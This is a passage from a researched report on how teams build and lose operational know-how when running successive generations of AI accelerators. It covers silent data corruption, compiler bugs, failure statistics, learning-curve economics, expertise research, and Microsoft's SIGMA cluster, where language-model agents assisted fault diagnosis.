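This took a few minutes, compared with many hours on earlier large runs. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real corruption, or about one step in 6,700. The other 94% were false alarms, but each added only one extra step, so the alarm could be very sensitive. Meta's engineers spent hours or days on each such investigation during the later H100 job.

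One corrupted step in 6,700 on TPU v5p and one event every week or two on TPU v4 aren't enough to tell whether v5p chips corrupt data more often than v4 chips. If a step took ten seconds, a figure chosen only for illustration, the newer run would have had a corrupted step about every 19 hours. But that run probably had more chips and certainly had more sensitive detection, and a single bad chip could corrupt several steps.

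Replay can also miss some faults. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated faults in H100s, distinguishes intermittent faults from a permanently stuck bit, which causes the same error every time. Repeating a step on the same chips would reproduce that error exactly, so the two results would match. A small error might not even look suspicious enough to trigger a repeat.

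Ironwood's hardware checks help with both problems. A self-test in the matrix unit runs patterns with known answers before the chip enters service and during operation. The vector unit, which does the other arithmetic, uses idle slots to repeat a sample of operations in a different part of the unit, so it can catch a stuck bit in one part. Jouppi and colleagues say that this check does not reduce performance and has consistently found defective chips that every other test had missed.

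Engineers learned on TPU v4 that repeating a computation reveals bad chips, automated the search for them on v5p, and built a version of that search into Ironwood. This is the clearest case of know-how surviving several TPU generations. It also gives reason to doubt the earlier figures, because chips that passed every older test could still give wrong answers.

### The compiler bug behind a workaround

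Old bugs can also persist in a design that lasts. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in the XLA compiler that affected its Claude language models. The bug occurred while serving finished models to users, not in training, but training on TPUs depends on the same compiler.

A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. This happened because the model calculated probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler had converted some operations to 32-bit to make them faster, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens highest.

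In August 2025 the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the program used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiled version sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

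The bug made answers worse without causing a crash or error message. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. It was hard to find because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on another model, Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

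Two unrelated bugs were also active. One sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. The other, a misconfiguration of TPU servers, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic runs Claude on TPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and the symptoms differed between platforms, so user complaints did not point to a single cause.

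Anthropic avoided the fault on its own by switching to an exact method for finding the top tokens. As an outside customer, it needed Google to repair the source, so it worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. The engineers' December workaround had protected users for eight months, but their incomplete explanation of why it worked misled them.

### Did continuity shorten the learning period?

Google's own engineers get a head start on new TPUs. Jouppi and colleagues write that tuned models are ready as soon as a new TPU appears, because the hardware and software teams work together before its release. They say that customers of outside chip suppliers, by contrast, can't start until the official release. Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* also says that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, works directly with the chip's designers.

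Optical switching helps too. A TPU v3 pod was unusable until technicians had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and every cable. From TPU v4 on, each cube could start work as soon as it was ready, so engineers could see how the first racks failed under real jobs while technicians were still installing the rest.

These are good reasons to expect a shorter learning period, but they come from Google, which designs TPUs and sells access to them, and there are no published failure records to test them against. Zu and colleagues report averages over two years. Gemini 2.5's training data runs to January 2025, 13 months after Google announced TPU v5p, so that run can't have finished in the chip's first year. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives a goodput of over 97% for TPU 8t, but this is a design target. A fair test would need monthly failure rates and repair times from the first installations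 of at least two generations.

Engineers may also now need to relearn the machines around the chip rather than the chip itself. Servers are the most common source of hardware failures in a TPU v4 pod, according to Zu and colleagues' figures, and the host processor has changed twice in 2026. TPU 8t replaced Google's previous x86 hosts with its own Arm-based Axion. In November, Vahdat (2026) brought the year's total to four new TPU systems in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. The 8tx returns to x86 with AMD's EPYC processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. Years of experience with an accelerator don't prepare engineers for faults in a new host, such as the missing Arm setting that slowed the GB200 cluster.

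## How fast does know-how lose value, and which parts last?

Settings and failure statistics can go out of date within months, even on unchanged hardware, but physical principles and methods of finding faults can outlast many accelerator generations. No published study seems to measure how much of each kind of know-how an operator loses when the hardware changes. The best evidence comes from records of learning on a single generation and from economists' studies of factories that switched products.

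### How much operators learned on the H100

Better software can make training much faster on the same chips. In Patel and Nishball's H100 tests, software improvements alone raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed used for training, from 34% to 54% during 2024 for a model the size of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). A run that took 100 days with the January software would have taken 63 days with the December version.

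NVIDIA's engineers wrote better kernels that combine several operations, and communication routines that tie up fewer of the GPU's processing units. Customers got these improvements by installing an update, without having to learn the techniques themselves. But the improved kernels use a matrix instruction that exists only on Hopper chips, so NVIDIA had to replace much of the code with new kernels for Blackwell, though the idea of combining operations still applied.

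In the 8-bit FP8 format, MFU rose less, from 29.5% to 39.5%. Because the H100's peak speed in FP8 is twice its 16-bit peak, these figures also show how much a team gained by switching to FP8:

January: 2 × 29.5 / 34 ≈ 1.7 times as fast

December: 2 × 39.5 / 54 ≈ 1.5 times as fast

A team that measured the gain in January and kept using that figure would have overestimated the gain by the end of the year, even on the same GPUs.

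A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025. Patel and Nishball put April 2025 at 23 months after mass deployment of the H100 began, although another start date they give would make it 27. The slight improvement is weak evidence that the H100's software had matured after about two years, because five months is a short period and the smaller model, which needs much less communication between GPUs, may have had less to gain. A fair test would have continued with the GPT-3-size model.

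### The early months of GPT-4.5

Failure rates also fall as engineers get to know new hardware, according to OpenAI staff who discussed the training of GPT-4.5 in an April 2025 video. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-generated notes on the video, quotes one of them as saying that with a new hardware generation, "failure rates are quite significant earlier in the run" and later "drop significantly". The notes add that an operator who plans for the later, steadier conditions can have poor availability at the start.

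Even a correct formula for the time between checkpoints gives a poor answer if the failure rate comes from an older machine. The 2,000-server cluster in the opening example fails every 4.8 hours, and with a one-minute save, the best interval between checkpoints is 24 minutes. If new hardware failed four times as often at first, keeping that interval would mean spending about 21% of the run on saving and repeated work. Shortening the interval to 12 minutes, which would then be the best choice, would reduce that share to about 17%.

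OpenAI gave no figures and did not name the chips, so it is unclear how much of the early trouble came from the hardware. The job had also grown. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying the team could not have used exactly the same software as for GPT-4. No single cluster was large enough, so the run had to span several, and the team had to change how it managed the training job's state. Some of OpenAI's know-how would have gone out of date even if the chips had stayed the same.

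The run was hard to keep going. Tootoonchian described the earlier system as "at the edge of what we could keep up with". At one point the estimated time to finish was around two years, but it fell as the team fixed problems during training.

Experienced engineers misjudged one of those problems. Several errors with different symptoms had appeared, and the team voted on the likely cause. The correct answer got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple summation function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training models. OpenAI mostly used its own kernels and relied on PyTorch for less important operations, so its program followed a code path that few other users hit. The bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, so it would have been easy to dismiss. An engineer found it by reading the code, and the fix removed a group of errors that had seemed unrelated.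 The team's habit of investigating rare crashes would be useful on any accelerator.

### A model of learning and forgetting

Economists have a simple way to describe how experience builds up and fades. Let K(t) be a team's stock of experience in month t, q(t) the experience it gains that month, and d the share it keeps from one month to the next:

K(t) = d × K(t − 1) + q(t)

Cost is then proportional to K^(−b). On a cluster, K could be the number of faults a team has diagnosed, and average hours per repair could replace cost. The exponent b sets how fast the team improves. With b = 0.32, each doubling of K reduces the hours per repair by about 20%, because 2^(−0.32) ≈ 0.8.

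If d, the share of its experience that a team retains each month, is less than 1, a team that gains the same amount each month can never hold more than 1/(1 − d) months' worth. In 2000, the economist Lanier Benkard estimated d at about 0.96 from Lockheed's production of the L-1011 airliner. At that rate, 61% of the company's experience would survive for a year, and the maximum would be 25 months' worth.

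That estimate may be too pessimistic. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a reply by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, who studied Lockheed's L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's MD-80. If workers forget quickly, costs should jump after a strike. They rose only slightly and soon returned to normal, perhaps because supervisors had worked on the production line during the strike and retained the knowledge. The three economists attribute most of the apparent forgetting to strikes, parts shortages and airlines that took parts from unfinished planes to repair their own. Their evidence is stronger for the MD-80, because they had to use a substitute for missing data on parts shortages at Lockheed.

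Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reached a similar conclusion about American shipyards in the Second World War. Using better data from the National Archives, Thompson found that the rate of forgetting was far below earlier estimates and may have been zero.

Anyone studying clusters could make the mistake these critics describe, for example by blaming lost familiarity for all the extra time Delta's H100 repairs took.

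### Forgetting and obsolescence

A team forgets when it loses knowledge that is still correct, for example because an engineer leaves. Obsolescence means that the team still has the knowledge but it no longer applies. Forgetting is gradual, whereas obsolescence can happen on the day a new rack arrives. The model can include it as a single cut, in which only a share s of the old experience counts on the new system:

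K(new system, first day) = s × K(old system, last day)

The two can differ greatly in size. At a learning rate of 20%, a team that did no work for a year and lost experience at the rate Benkard estimated would return with costs 17% higher. If a team changed to a system on which only a tenth of its experience applied, its costs would be 2.1 times as high. It would recover quickly at first. If it had built up its old experience steadily over 24 months without forgetting any, its useful experience would double in the first 2.4 months on the new system, cutting costs by 20%, but returning to the old level would take almost 22 months.

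Teams can prevent much forgetting by writing procedures down and having more than one person learn them. Neither prevents obsolescence, and following an outdated procedure, such as rebooting only the failed machine on a GB200 rack, can do damage. A trained AI model does not forget facts while unused, but its knowledge also goes out of date. It keeps reproducing an older generation's error codes unless somebody retrains it or gives it newer documents.

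### What carried over between memory chips

The closest thing to a measurement of s comes from memory-chip factories. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the main type of computer memory. With each generation, as many as 90% of the chips could be faulty at first, and this could fall below 10% with experience. Costs fell by an average of 20% each time experience doubled, and a company learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a competitor making one.

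Irwin and Klenow then estimated how much the experience of making one chip of the previous generation counted toward making the next. It counted as much as making 0.36 of a new chip in the move from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit memory, and 0.13 in the move from 256 kilobits to 1 megabit. The estimate for 64-kilobit chips was 0.31, but it was too uncertain to rule out zero. In the other four cases, old experience made almost no difference. Consistent with these estimates, seven companies with no DRAM experience successfully entered the market at the 64-kilobit generation, while five others left.

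Irwin and Klenow found that having made more of the old chips usually gave a company little extra advantage. Old know-how could still have been valuable, because their calculation allows each company its own constant level of cost, and lasting engineering skill would mostly show up there. The cost figures are also estimates, inferred from prices and market shares because manufacturers kept their costs secret.

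Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found the opposite for EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power, where learning between generations was "pervasive". Both results may be right, since some product changes preserve more of the manufacturing process than others. New accelerators also differ in how much they preserve. The GB300 kept the GB200's rack, but the GB200 had replaced almost everything around the H100.

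Other research on chip factories suggests that timing and location also matter. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, which also covers DRAM, found that companies learn more early in a product's life. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, improvement comes from deliberate work to raise the share of good chips, rather than automatically from making more chips. Engineers also lose some knowledge when they move a new process out of the plant that developed it, because some of what they learned is specific to that plant, much as the NVLink trouble was specific to Delta.

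This evidence is old, and it is about making chips, which is a different business from running clusters. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a 2025 slide deck, notes that the industry has changed significantly since Irwin and Klenow's study. Product cycles then lasted three to five years, so a manufacturer that had to start again had far longer to benefit from what it learned.

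### What a shorter product cycle costs

Suppose a crew recognizes none of a new system's faults on the first day, improves steadily, and recognizes all of them after 12 months. If a new system arrives every 24 months, the crew recognizes 75% of faults on average, and all of them for half the time. If one arrives every 12 months, the average is 50%, and the crew can recognize every fault only as the next system arrives.

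On the cluster of 2,000 servers, a familiar fault took half an hour to repair and an unfamiliar one took two hours. Over a whole product cycle, the cluster would be idle for these shares of the time:

| Know-how that carries over | New system every 12 months | New system every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 15% |
| Half | 12% | 11% |
| All | 9% | 9% |

Halving the time between accelerator generations leads to a loss of about five percentage points if no know-how carries over, but less than two if half does. Know-how that carries over is therefore more valuable when new generations arrive more often.

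With a new system every 12 months, a crew that carried nothing over but learned twice as fast, mastering each system in six months, would cut idle time from 20% to 15%. Carrying over half its know-how instead would cut idle time to 12%, because the crew would recognize some faults from the first day and also finish learning in six months. This advantage depends on steady improvement. If the crew learned most in the first weeks, as the memory-chip research suggests, the two approaches would reduce idle time by about the same amount.

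In practice, operators can make the change easier by skipping a generation. They also usually keep older hardware running after the new hardware arrives, so what they know about H100s stays useful for as long as they have H100s. But an operator who buys every generation and keeps each for four years would have four kinds of system to maintain at once, which leaves less time to learn each one.

The twelve-month figure is also only an illustration. Reflection made large gains after about three weeks on the same GB300 racks, while software for the H100 was still improving rapidly in the chip's second year. Teams may learn to recover from common failures in weeks, but learning to use most of a chip's speed can take longer than the current gap between generations.

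### Which know-how lasts longest

The four kinds of know-how from the opening section go out of date at very different rates. The estimates in this table are rough judgments based on the cases so far.

| Kind of know-how | Example | Likely lifespan | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical principles | Cooling: how much heat flowing water carries away | Decades | Operators stop using that type of equipment |
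| Diagnostic methods | Signal quality: swapping parts to see whether errors move | Many generations | Engineers can no longer separate or exchange the parts |
| Failure statistics for a fleet | Memory errors: the rate per gigabyte | Months to a generation or two | Repairs, aging or a new type of memory |
| Facts about one product | Configuration: the best number of network queues | One software release to one generation | An update or a new network |

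**Cooling.** It takes about 4.2 kilojoules to warm a kilogram of water by 1°C. To remove 120 kilowatts with water that warms by 10°C, a rack therefore needs

120 / (4.2 × 10) ≈ 2.9 kilograms, or liters, a second

If the flow fell by half and the heat stayed the same, the water would warm by 20°C. An engineer can use this relationship to check the cooling of any rack from its flow rate and two water temperatures, without knowing any error codes. But a principle can stay true and become less useful. Knowledge of how air moves through a server was useful with the H100 but is much less useful in a liquid-cooled rack.

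The rule of thumb that a healthy link has no errors went out of date between the A100 and the H100. The A100's NVLink used two voltage levels to represent data, and the H100's uses four. In the same voltage range, the gaps between levels are a third as large, so noise causes more errors, most of which the hardware routinely corrects. An engineer who still followed the old rule would suspect good links. The method for diagnosing a bad link, comparing it with its neighbors and then swapping parts, still works.

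Argonne National Laboratory's August 2026 course on large training runs (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) draws on Aurora, which has Intel GPUs, and Polaris, which has NVIDIA A100s. It covers checkpointing, shared file systems and automatic restarts, with code that avoids NVIDIA's CUDA. The lessons come from two manufacturers' chips, which is some evidence that they last, though a course will naturally favor material that applies widely.

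Delta's memory error rate per gigabyte on the A100 predicted the H100's total fairly well. The same rule would predict no change from GB300 to Vera Rubin, since both have 288 GB per GPU. That is a reasonable first guess for ordering spare parts, but Vera Rubin uses a new type of memory, HBM4, so operators may need to replace the estimate once they have their own error counts. Statistics about the causes of failures can go out of date even sooner, as Meta's did between two H100 jobs.

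Configuration has the shortest life of all. The queue setting that fixed one GB300 cluster may already matter little on a network with MRC.

Know-how that goes out of date quickly is less of a problem if it can be replaced quickly. An engineer or an agent can look up a new setting in minutes if somebody has documented it, but a failure rate can take months to measure. In the first months of a new accelerator generation, operators are therefore likely to lack statistics for longer than they lack facts such as settings.

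### Do human experts adapt?

The main argument for human experts is that some kinds of know-how last. An engineer who understands heat and electrical noise, and who has isolated faults by swapping parts on three generations of accelerators, can use that knowledge and experience on a fourth. But experts may not apply what they know when familiar facts change.

*Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. A routine expert carries out a procedure quickly and accurately without knowing why it works, like an amateur gardener following instructions in a greenhouse with automatic climate control. This skill is useful only while the materials and tools stay the same. An adaptive expert also understands what the procedure acts on and can therefore change the procedure or invent another, like a farmer who can cope with odd weather or a plant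 disease.

Practice alone does not produce this flexibility. Hatano and Inagaki describe abacus experts who could repeat 15 digits, forward or backward, by picturing them on an abacus, but who could still remember only about seven letters, as most people can.

The two psychologists suspect that variation makes the difference, because it forces people to modify what they do and lets them see the results. They present this as speculation, with little evidence behind it, and they developed it to explain how children learn. If they are right, working across several accelerator generations should be good training. But software now handles most failures, so although the few left over are probably the most instructive, a new engineer will get less practice than one who started on the A100.

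Experience can also make people less flexible. Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, links this to cognitive entrenchment, meaning that an expert's understanding of a subject has become very stable. Dane thinks experts can avoid it, because it also depends on the work they do and what they pay attention to.

The best measurements come from chess. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave players positions with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one. The familiar solution often kept even experts from finding the better one. It reduced their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. But the effect was smaller for stronger players, so more expertise also protected against the problem that expertise caused.

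An earlier experiment by Saariluoma, which Bilalić and colleagues describe, shows that the better solution was not simply too hard to find. When both solutions were available, players chose the familiar one 67% of the time and the best one only 11% of the time. When Saariluoma moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, a matched group found the best one 69% of the time. Each group had only six players, but the difference is large.

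If engineers behave like chess players, old habits will do the most harm when they still seem to work. The GB300 fault that took 67 days to appear could easily have misled an engineer in this way. When a habit fails at once, the engineer notices and tries something else.

Bilalić and colleagues also discuss a study in which Frensch and Sternberg changed the rules of bridge. Deep changes to the rules caused experts more trouble than novices, though the experts still played better. Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules make a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. That is a fair objection to using the study as proof that experts are inflexible in their own field, but it matters less here because a new rack design also changes the rules engineers work by. This evidence suggests that a hardware change will set experienced engineers back more than beginners, but that they will still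 be the better choice for an operator.

*Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making* argues that managers need to know when to rely on habit and when to explore. A sensible rule for a cluster team would be to treat a repair on a new system as provisional until a test confirms the cause, even if the error has gone away.

Human judgment also has weaknesses unrelated to new hardware. At Meta, measurement was better than researchers' own lists at finding bad nodes, and at OpenAI, a patient search of the code did better than a vote. Software can do much of this measuring and searching.

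Physical access is a more secure advantage, but expertise does not guarantee it. Many engineers who run training jobs rent their machines from a cloud company and never touch them. A technician at the site can swap two trays on instructions from a distant engineer or an agent. The technician can also notice a bent pin, a dirty connector or a damp patch under a coolant hose that no sensor has recorded. Recognizing that such a detail matters may take years of experience.

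## What happened when Microsoft trained on immature accelerators with AI-assisted diagnosis?

Microsoft's cluster recovered from failures about 16 times faster in July 2025 than in March, but fixed rules produced most of that gain. The AI agents the team built for unknown faults were not yet running on the live system. *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper, is still the most direct public evidence of how a team with AI tools learned to run unfamiliar accelerators. The cluster had between 1,688 and 2,144 accelerators, and the team used 2,048 for 75 days to train a mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion parameters.

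The paper describes the accelerators as early-life hardware, meaning that their faults were not yet well documented and their software was still changing. It does not name them, but they were probably AMD chips, because one of the cluster's error messages is almost identical to one in *amd lumi debug*, the OPALX software project's notes on debugging on AMD GPUs. It is unclear whether the chip was newly released or only new to this team.

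### Failures without error codes

Early on, Microsoft's cluster had 5.52 disruptions a day on more than 1,600 accelerators, or at most about 3.5 a day per 1,000 accelerators. Reflection's GB300 run had 0.83 recoveries a day per 1,000 accelerators, and Meta's Llama 3 run had 0.47 interruptions. Microsoft may have counted disruptions on nodes that no large job was using, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

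For jobs on more than 1,440 accelerators, the median time to failure was 2.67 hours. The mean, which engineers usually quote, is longer. If failures occur at a constant rate, it is the median divided by ln 2:

2.67 / 0.693 ≈ 3.9 hours

The daily count of 5.52 disruptions gives a similar figure, one every 4.3 hours. Many jobs failed within their first 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data or a checkpoint. The team concluded that some nodes were probably faulty before the jobs began.

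Engineers often had little to look up after a failure. Some faults produced only a vague system error or a silent hang, and new types kept appearing as the hardware and software changed. Alerts designed for mature accelerators often missed these faults. Experts then had to read logs and compare measurements by hand while the whole job was stopped. A six-hour recovery on 2,048 accelerators wastes more than 12,000 accelerator-hours.

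### Wrong results from the math libraries

Some of the software also calculated incorrectly. The vendor's attention code produced wrong gradients (the corrections that training uses to update the model). The matrix library gave different results for identical blocks of numbers. A routine that runs many small matrix multiplications together failed on some accelerators when the team spread the model's experts across them. Errors in a normalization step also accumulated.

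These bugs made other problems harder to diagnose. One failure wasted only about 43 minutes of training, but the team took four days to trace it to the attention code. Two other failures took 11 and 14 days to diagnose, and both came from mistakes in the model's design. One of them wasted 15 days of training. The engineers would probably have suspected the design sooner on familiar hardware, but here they also had to consider the chip and its libraries.

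To separate the two, the team ran each part of the model on the new accelerators and on an established platform, then compared the results after ten training updates. A similarity score of 1 means two sets of numbers point in the same direction, and the team investigated anything below 0.99. The attention layer's parameters scored 0.16. Some less worrying differences came from how each platform generates random numbers.

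After these checks, the 75-day run had only one stability problem, which the team fixed by changing how the model balances work among its experts. The method relies on older hardware to supply the correct answers, so an operator who had replaced an entire fleet at once could not use it.

### How the system handles a fault

Microsoft's design combines ordinary automation with language-model agents:

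1. Before the scheduler gives a node to a job, the node has to pass a quick or a full set of tests.
2. Operators list the telemetry they want in a short configuration file. They can add a driver log or a network counter without rewriting the collection software, which cuts the wait for new data from weeks to minutes.
3. Software compares a job's speed and other measurements with earlier runs. A large drop starts a search for the cause.
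4. Fixed rules check for known faults.
5. If no rule matches, one agent proposes a cause, such as a network problem. A second writes Python code that scores how far each node differs from the other nodes and from its own past. A third judges the scores and either names a node or returns comments for another attempt.
6. The platform removes the suspect node and checks whether the job recovers.
7. Three more agents turn the solved case into a rule. One writes it as code, one repairs any errors, and one tests it on data that the first did not use. They reject a new version if it is less accurate than the last.
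8. If the node needs repair, software files a ticket with Microsoft's cloud division, which moves the virtual machine to a healthy host. The new node then has to pass the tests too.

Removing a node is a good test of whether it caused the problem when a job is constantly slow, but a weaker one when the fault comes and goes. If a job fails every 3.9 hours on average, it will run for an hour without failing about 77% of the time even if the platform removes the wrong node.

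The tests in the first step build on earlier work at Microsoft, described in *SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had no list of defective parts from which to set a passing score, and hardware specifications did not predict the speed of real workloads, so they grouped nodes with similar benchmark results and derived the passing standard from those groups. In two years of use, the tests identified 10.36% of nodes as defective. The choice of test matters because one fault on A100s appeared only when the GPUs calculated and communicated at the same time, and tests of calculation or communication alone missed it.

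### Why comparing nodes needs no fault history

Like Lablup's team and Liu and colleagues at Amazon, Microsoft's agents compare nodes doing nearly the same work. A program can then pick out a faulty node even if nobody has seen the fault before. Microsoft divided its model into eight stages, with the experts in eight groups, so each accelerator should have had 31 others doing equivalent work.

Deng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Minder*, describe a detector that ByteDance had run for over a year. For each metric, it reduces the noise in the data and calculates every machine's total distance from the others:

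D(i) = sum over all machines j of the distance between i and j

Minder flags the machine with the largest total if it stands out clearly enough for long enough. On 150 faults, Minder found 88%, and about 90% of its alarms were correct. It can detect a new type of fault if the fault changes one of the metrics it monitors, but it can't identify the cause.

Deng and colleagues report that Minder's average reaction time is 3.6 seconds, compared with more than half an hour by hand, but this covers only fetching and processing the data. Minder runs about every eight minutes and waits until a machine has stood out for four minutes, so an alarm can come several minutes after the fault.

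ByteDance has also used comparison to diagnose hung jobs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes software that collects each process's call stack, the list of functions it is running, and groups identical stacks. The software treats the largest groups as healthy, identifies the parallel group that the outliers share, and removes that group's machines without first finding the cause. Meta's tool for slow jobs compares the time that each GPU spends in communication. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the GPU causing the delay usually has the shortest time, because it joins last and the others wait for it. None of these comparisons needs a language model, and Meta's analysis takes less than five seconds, even for 32,000 GPUs.

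Peer comparisons fail when the peers go wrong together. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) requires more than half of each group to be healthy before identifying a node as faulty. With only two nodes, a comparison can show that they disagree but not which one is at fault. If every node is slow, or has the same wrong answer, none stands out. A bug in a math library can easily cause this, since all the accelerators run the same library. That is why Microsoft's comparison with an established platform was useful.

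Faults in shared parts cause similar trouble. A switch restart at ByteDance could take 32 of about 600 machines offline. Minder could barely identify the source, because the effects spread within milliseconds and its data came only once a second. On an NVL72 rack, a faulty switch chip reduces the bandwidth of all 18 compute trays, so an operator would have to compare the rack with others.

A hang can also make every node look the same. *Argos* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a job on 256 A100s that stalled for half an hour while its GPUs showed high utilization, because they were busy waiting for one another. The engineers' alerts missed it. Comparing utilization with the job's own past would have helped, since it normally varies during training. But Wang warns that past behavior is a less stable reference, because normal speeds and values change with the inputs and as the model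 learns. Microsoft's agents compare nodes both with one another and with the job's past.

### What improved from March to July 2025

| | March | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average job recovery time, hours | 2.52 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Hardware failures recovered automatically | 43% | 88% | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| Longest run of a large job before a failure, hours | 24 | 37 | 26 | 56 | 80 |
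| Time to detect a bad node and test its replacement, hours | 56 | 31 | 29 | 17 | 5 |
| Accelerator-hours available | 86% | 96% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Accelerator-hours assigned to jobs | 13% | 85% | 86% | 95% | 95% |
| Accelerator-hours in effective use | 12% | 85% | 86% | 95% | 94% |

The team puts the improvement in effective use at 7.9 times, from 11.96% to 94.45%. Most of this reflects a cluster that was hardly used in March, when jobs had only 13.28% of its time. The increase splits into two factors:

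94.54 / 13.28 ≈ 7.1 times as much time assigned to jobs

99.9% / 90.1% ≈ 1.1 times as much useful work per assigned hour

Unreliable nodes could explain only a little of the low use in March, since 86% of accelerator-hours were available. Frequent failures may also have discouraged people from starting large jobs, but the paper has no figure for how many wanted to. April is a fairer starting point, and effective use rose by a factor of 1.11 from April to July.

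March is a weak baseline for other figures too. The accelerators did about 168,000 hours of useful work that month, enough to run a 1,440-accelerator job for less than five days. The automatic recovery rates would fit 10 of 23 failures in March and 45 of 46 in July, or multiples of those numbers. *SIGMA* also describes recovery in March as entirely manual, which conflicts with its own figure of 43% automatic recovery.

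The longest run depends partly on luck and on how many runs there are. If failures occur at a constant rate, the expected longest of n runs is the mean multiplied by (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). Going from 23 runs to 46 would lengthen it by only 18%, but the longest run more than tripled, so the failure rate probably fell. Testing nodes before each job is a plausible reason, but weak parts had also had time to fail, the accelerators' software had changed, and Microsoft had no untreated cluster for comparison.

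In the paper's overview, the time to return a node to service falls from 116 to 12 hours. These times are longer than those in the table, which assume that a replacement is available immediately, so the difference may be time spent waiting for repairs.

### How much did the agents contribute?

The paper credits the faster recovery to rules-based detection and recovery, which the team introduced in April. The monthly figures support this, since recovery time fell by 2.15 hours between March and April, 91% of the total improvement by July.

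This is plausible because simple measures resolve many failures elsewhere. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine after a real-time check resolved 33% of failures, and retrying resolved another 23%. Only about 1% needed the company's most elaborate test, in which engineers rerun a smaller version of the job on different groups of machines.

*SIGMA* presents the diagnostic agents as part of the platform in its main text, but states in an appendix that the AI fault system had "not yet been deployed online". Engineers used it offline to help with investigations, so the agents did not carry out the automatic recoveries in the table. Some of the rules the agents wrote may have gone into service, but the paper does not count these rules or measure their contribution.

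The appendix gives two successful cases. In one, a job on 2,048 accelerators kept hanging in April with a memory access error. A mistake in a user's program can cause this error without lasting harm, but a hardware or driver fault can also stop later jobs on that node. The agents compared examples of both and, after three rounds of correction, produced a rule for telling them apart within an hour. The rule combined the wording in the logs with a ranking of the nodes by their memory measurements. The paper says the rule was accurate but gives no error rate. The agents needed past examples with known causes, so this case shows how they can help when a fault recurs, not when it first appears.

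The second case, from July, is closer to a first encounter with a problem. Many accelerators in a job suddenly returned "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. The agents identified the compute circuits or the memory as possible causes and used their code to find seven nodes with unusual measurements. They then searched logs from recent jobs and chose one node because it had repeatedly produced abnormal messages and its trouble had begun earliest. According to the paper, removing that node confirmed the diagnosis.

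In this case the agents did more than compare peers, since the comparison left seven suspects. But ByteDance has a simpler test for the same symptom. Every machine runs one training step of a small model on identical input, and software checks that the results match to the last bit. If the fault is reproducible, this test finds the faulty machine without any reasoning about logs. Intermittent faults are harder to find, and ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to identify the faulty GPUs. An agent that can use old logs would be most valuable for intermittent faults, but one success is little evidence of how often it would identify the right node.

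Gu and colleagues took better measurements of the rule-writing agents, testing the same three-agent design on 20 hardware metrics from one of Microsoft's AI training platforms. Their system had an F1 score of 0.93, compared with 0.72 for the best existing method. F1 is high only if most alarms are correct and the system finds most of the faults. The 0.93 score used the best of five attempts for each metric, and the agents learned from data with the faults already labeled.

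The testing loop was essential, since rules that a language model wrote without it averaged only 0.13 on a public dataset, while the best conventional detector scored 0.82. The finished rules are ordinary code, so they check live data without a language model and give the same answer every time. Gu and colleagues used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably write better rules.

Microsoft measured the accuracy of only one language-model tool on the cluster itself, a chatbot for questions about jobs and cluster data. It answered 88% of 90 test questions correctly, compared with 46% for a simpler version. Other operators also still relied on people for diagnosis in mid-2026. *ARGUS* (2026), which covers diagnosis in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that engineers still had to confirm root causes, although early trials of agents had cut diagnosis time from tens of minutes to a few.

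### Two slowdowns that were not the chip's fault

Language models did help Microsoft's team find two causes of uneven training speed that it had not known about. The first was old data in the host servers' memory. The operating system caches file indexes so that training data loads quickly. When the scheduler moved a job, the memory on its new nodes could still be full of cached data from earlier runs, and the operating system interrupted the job at random moments to clear that data. The team now empties the cache before each job.

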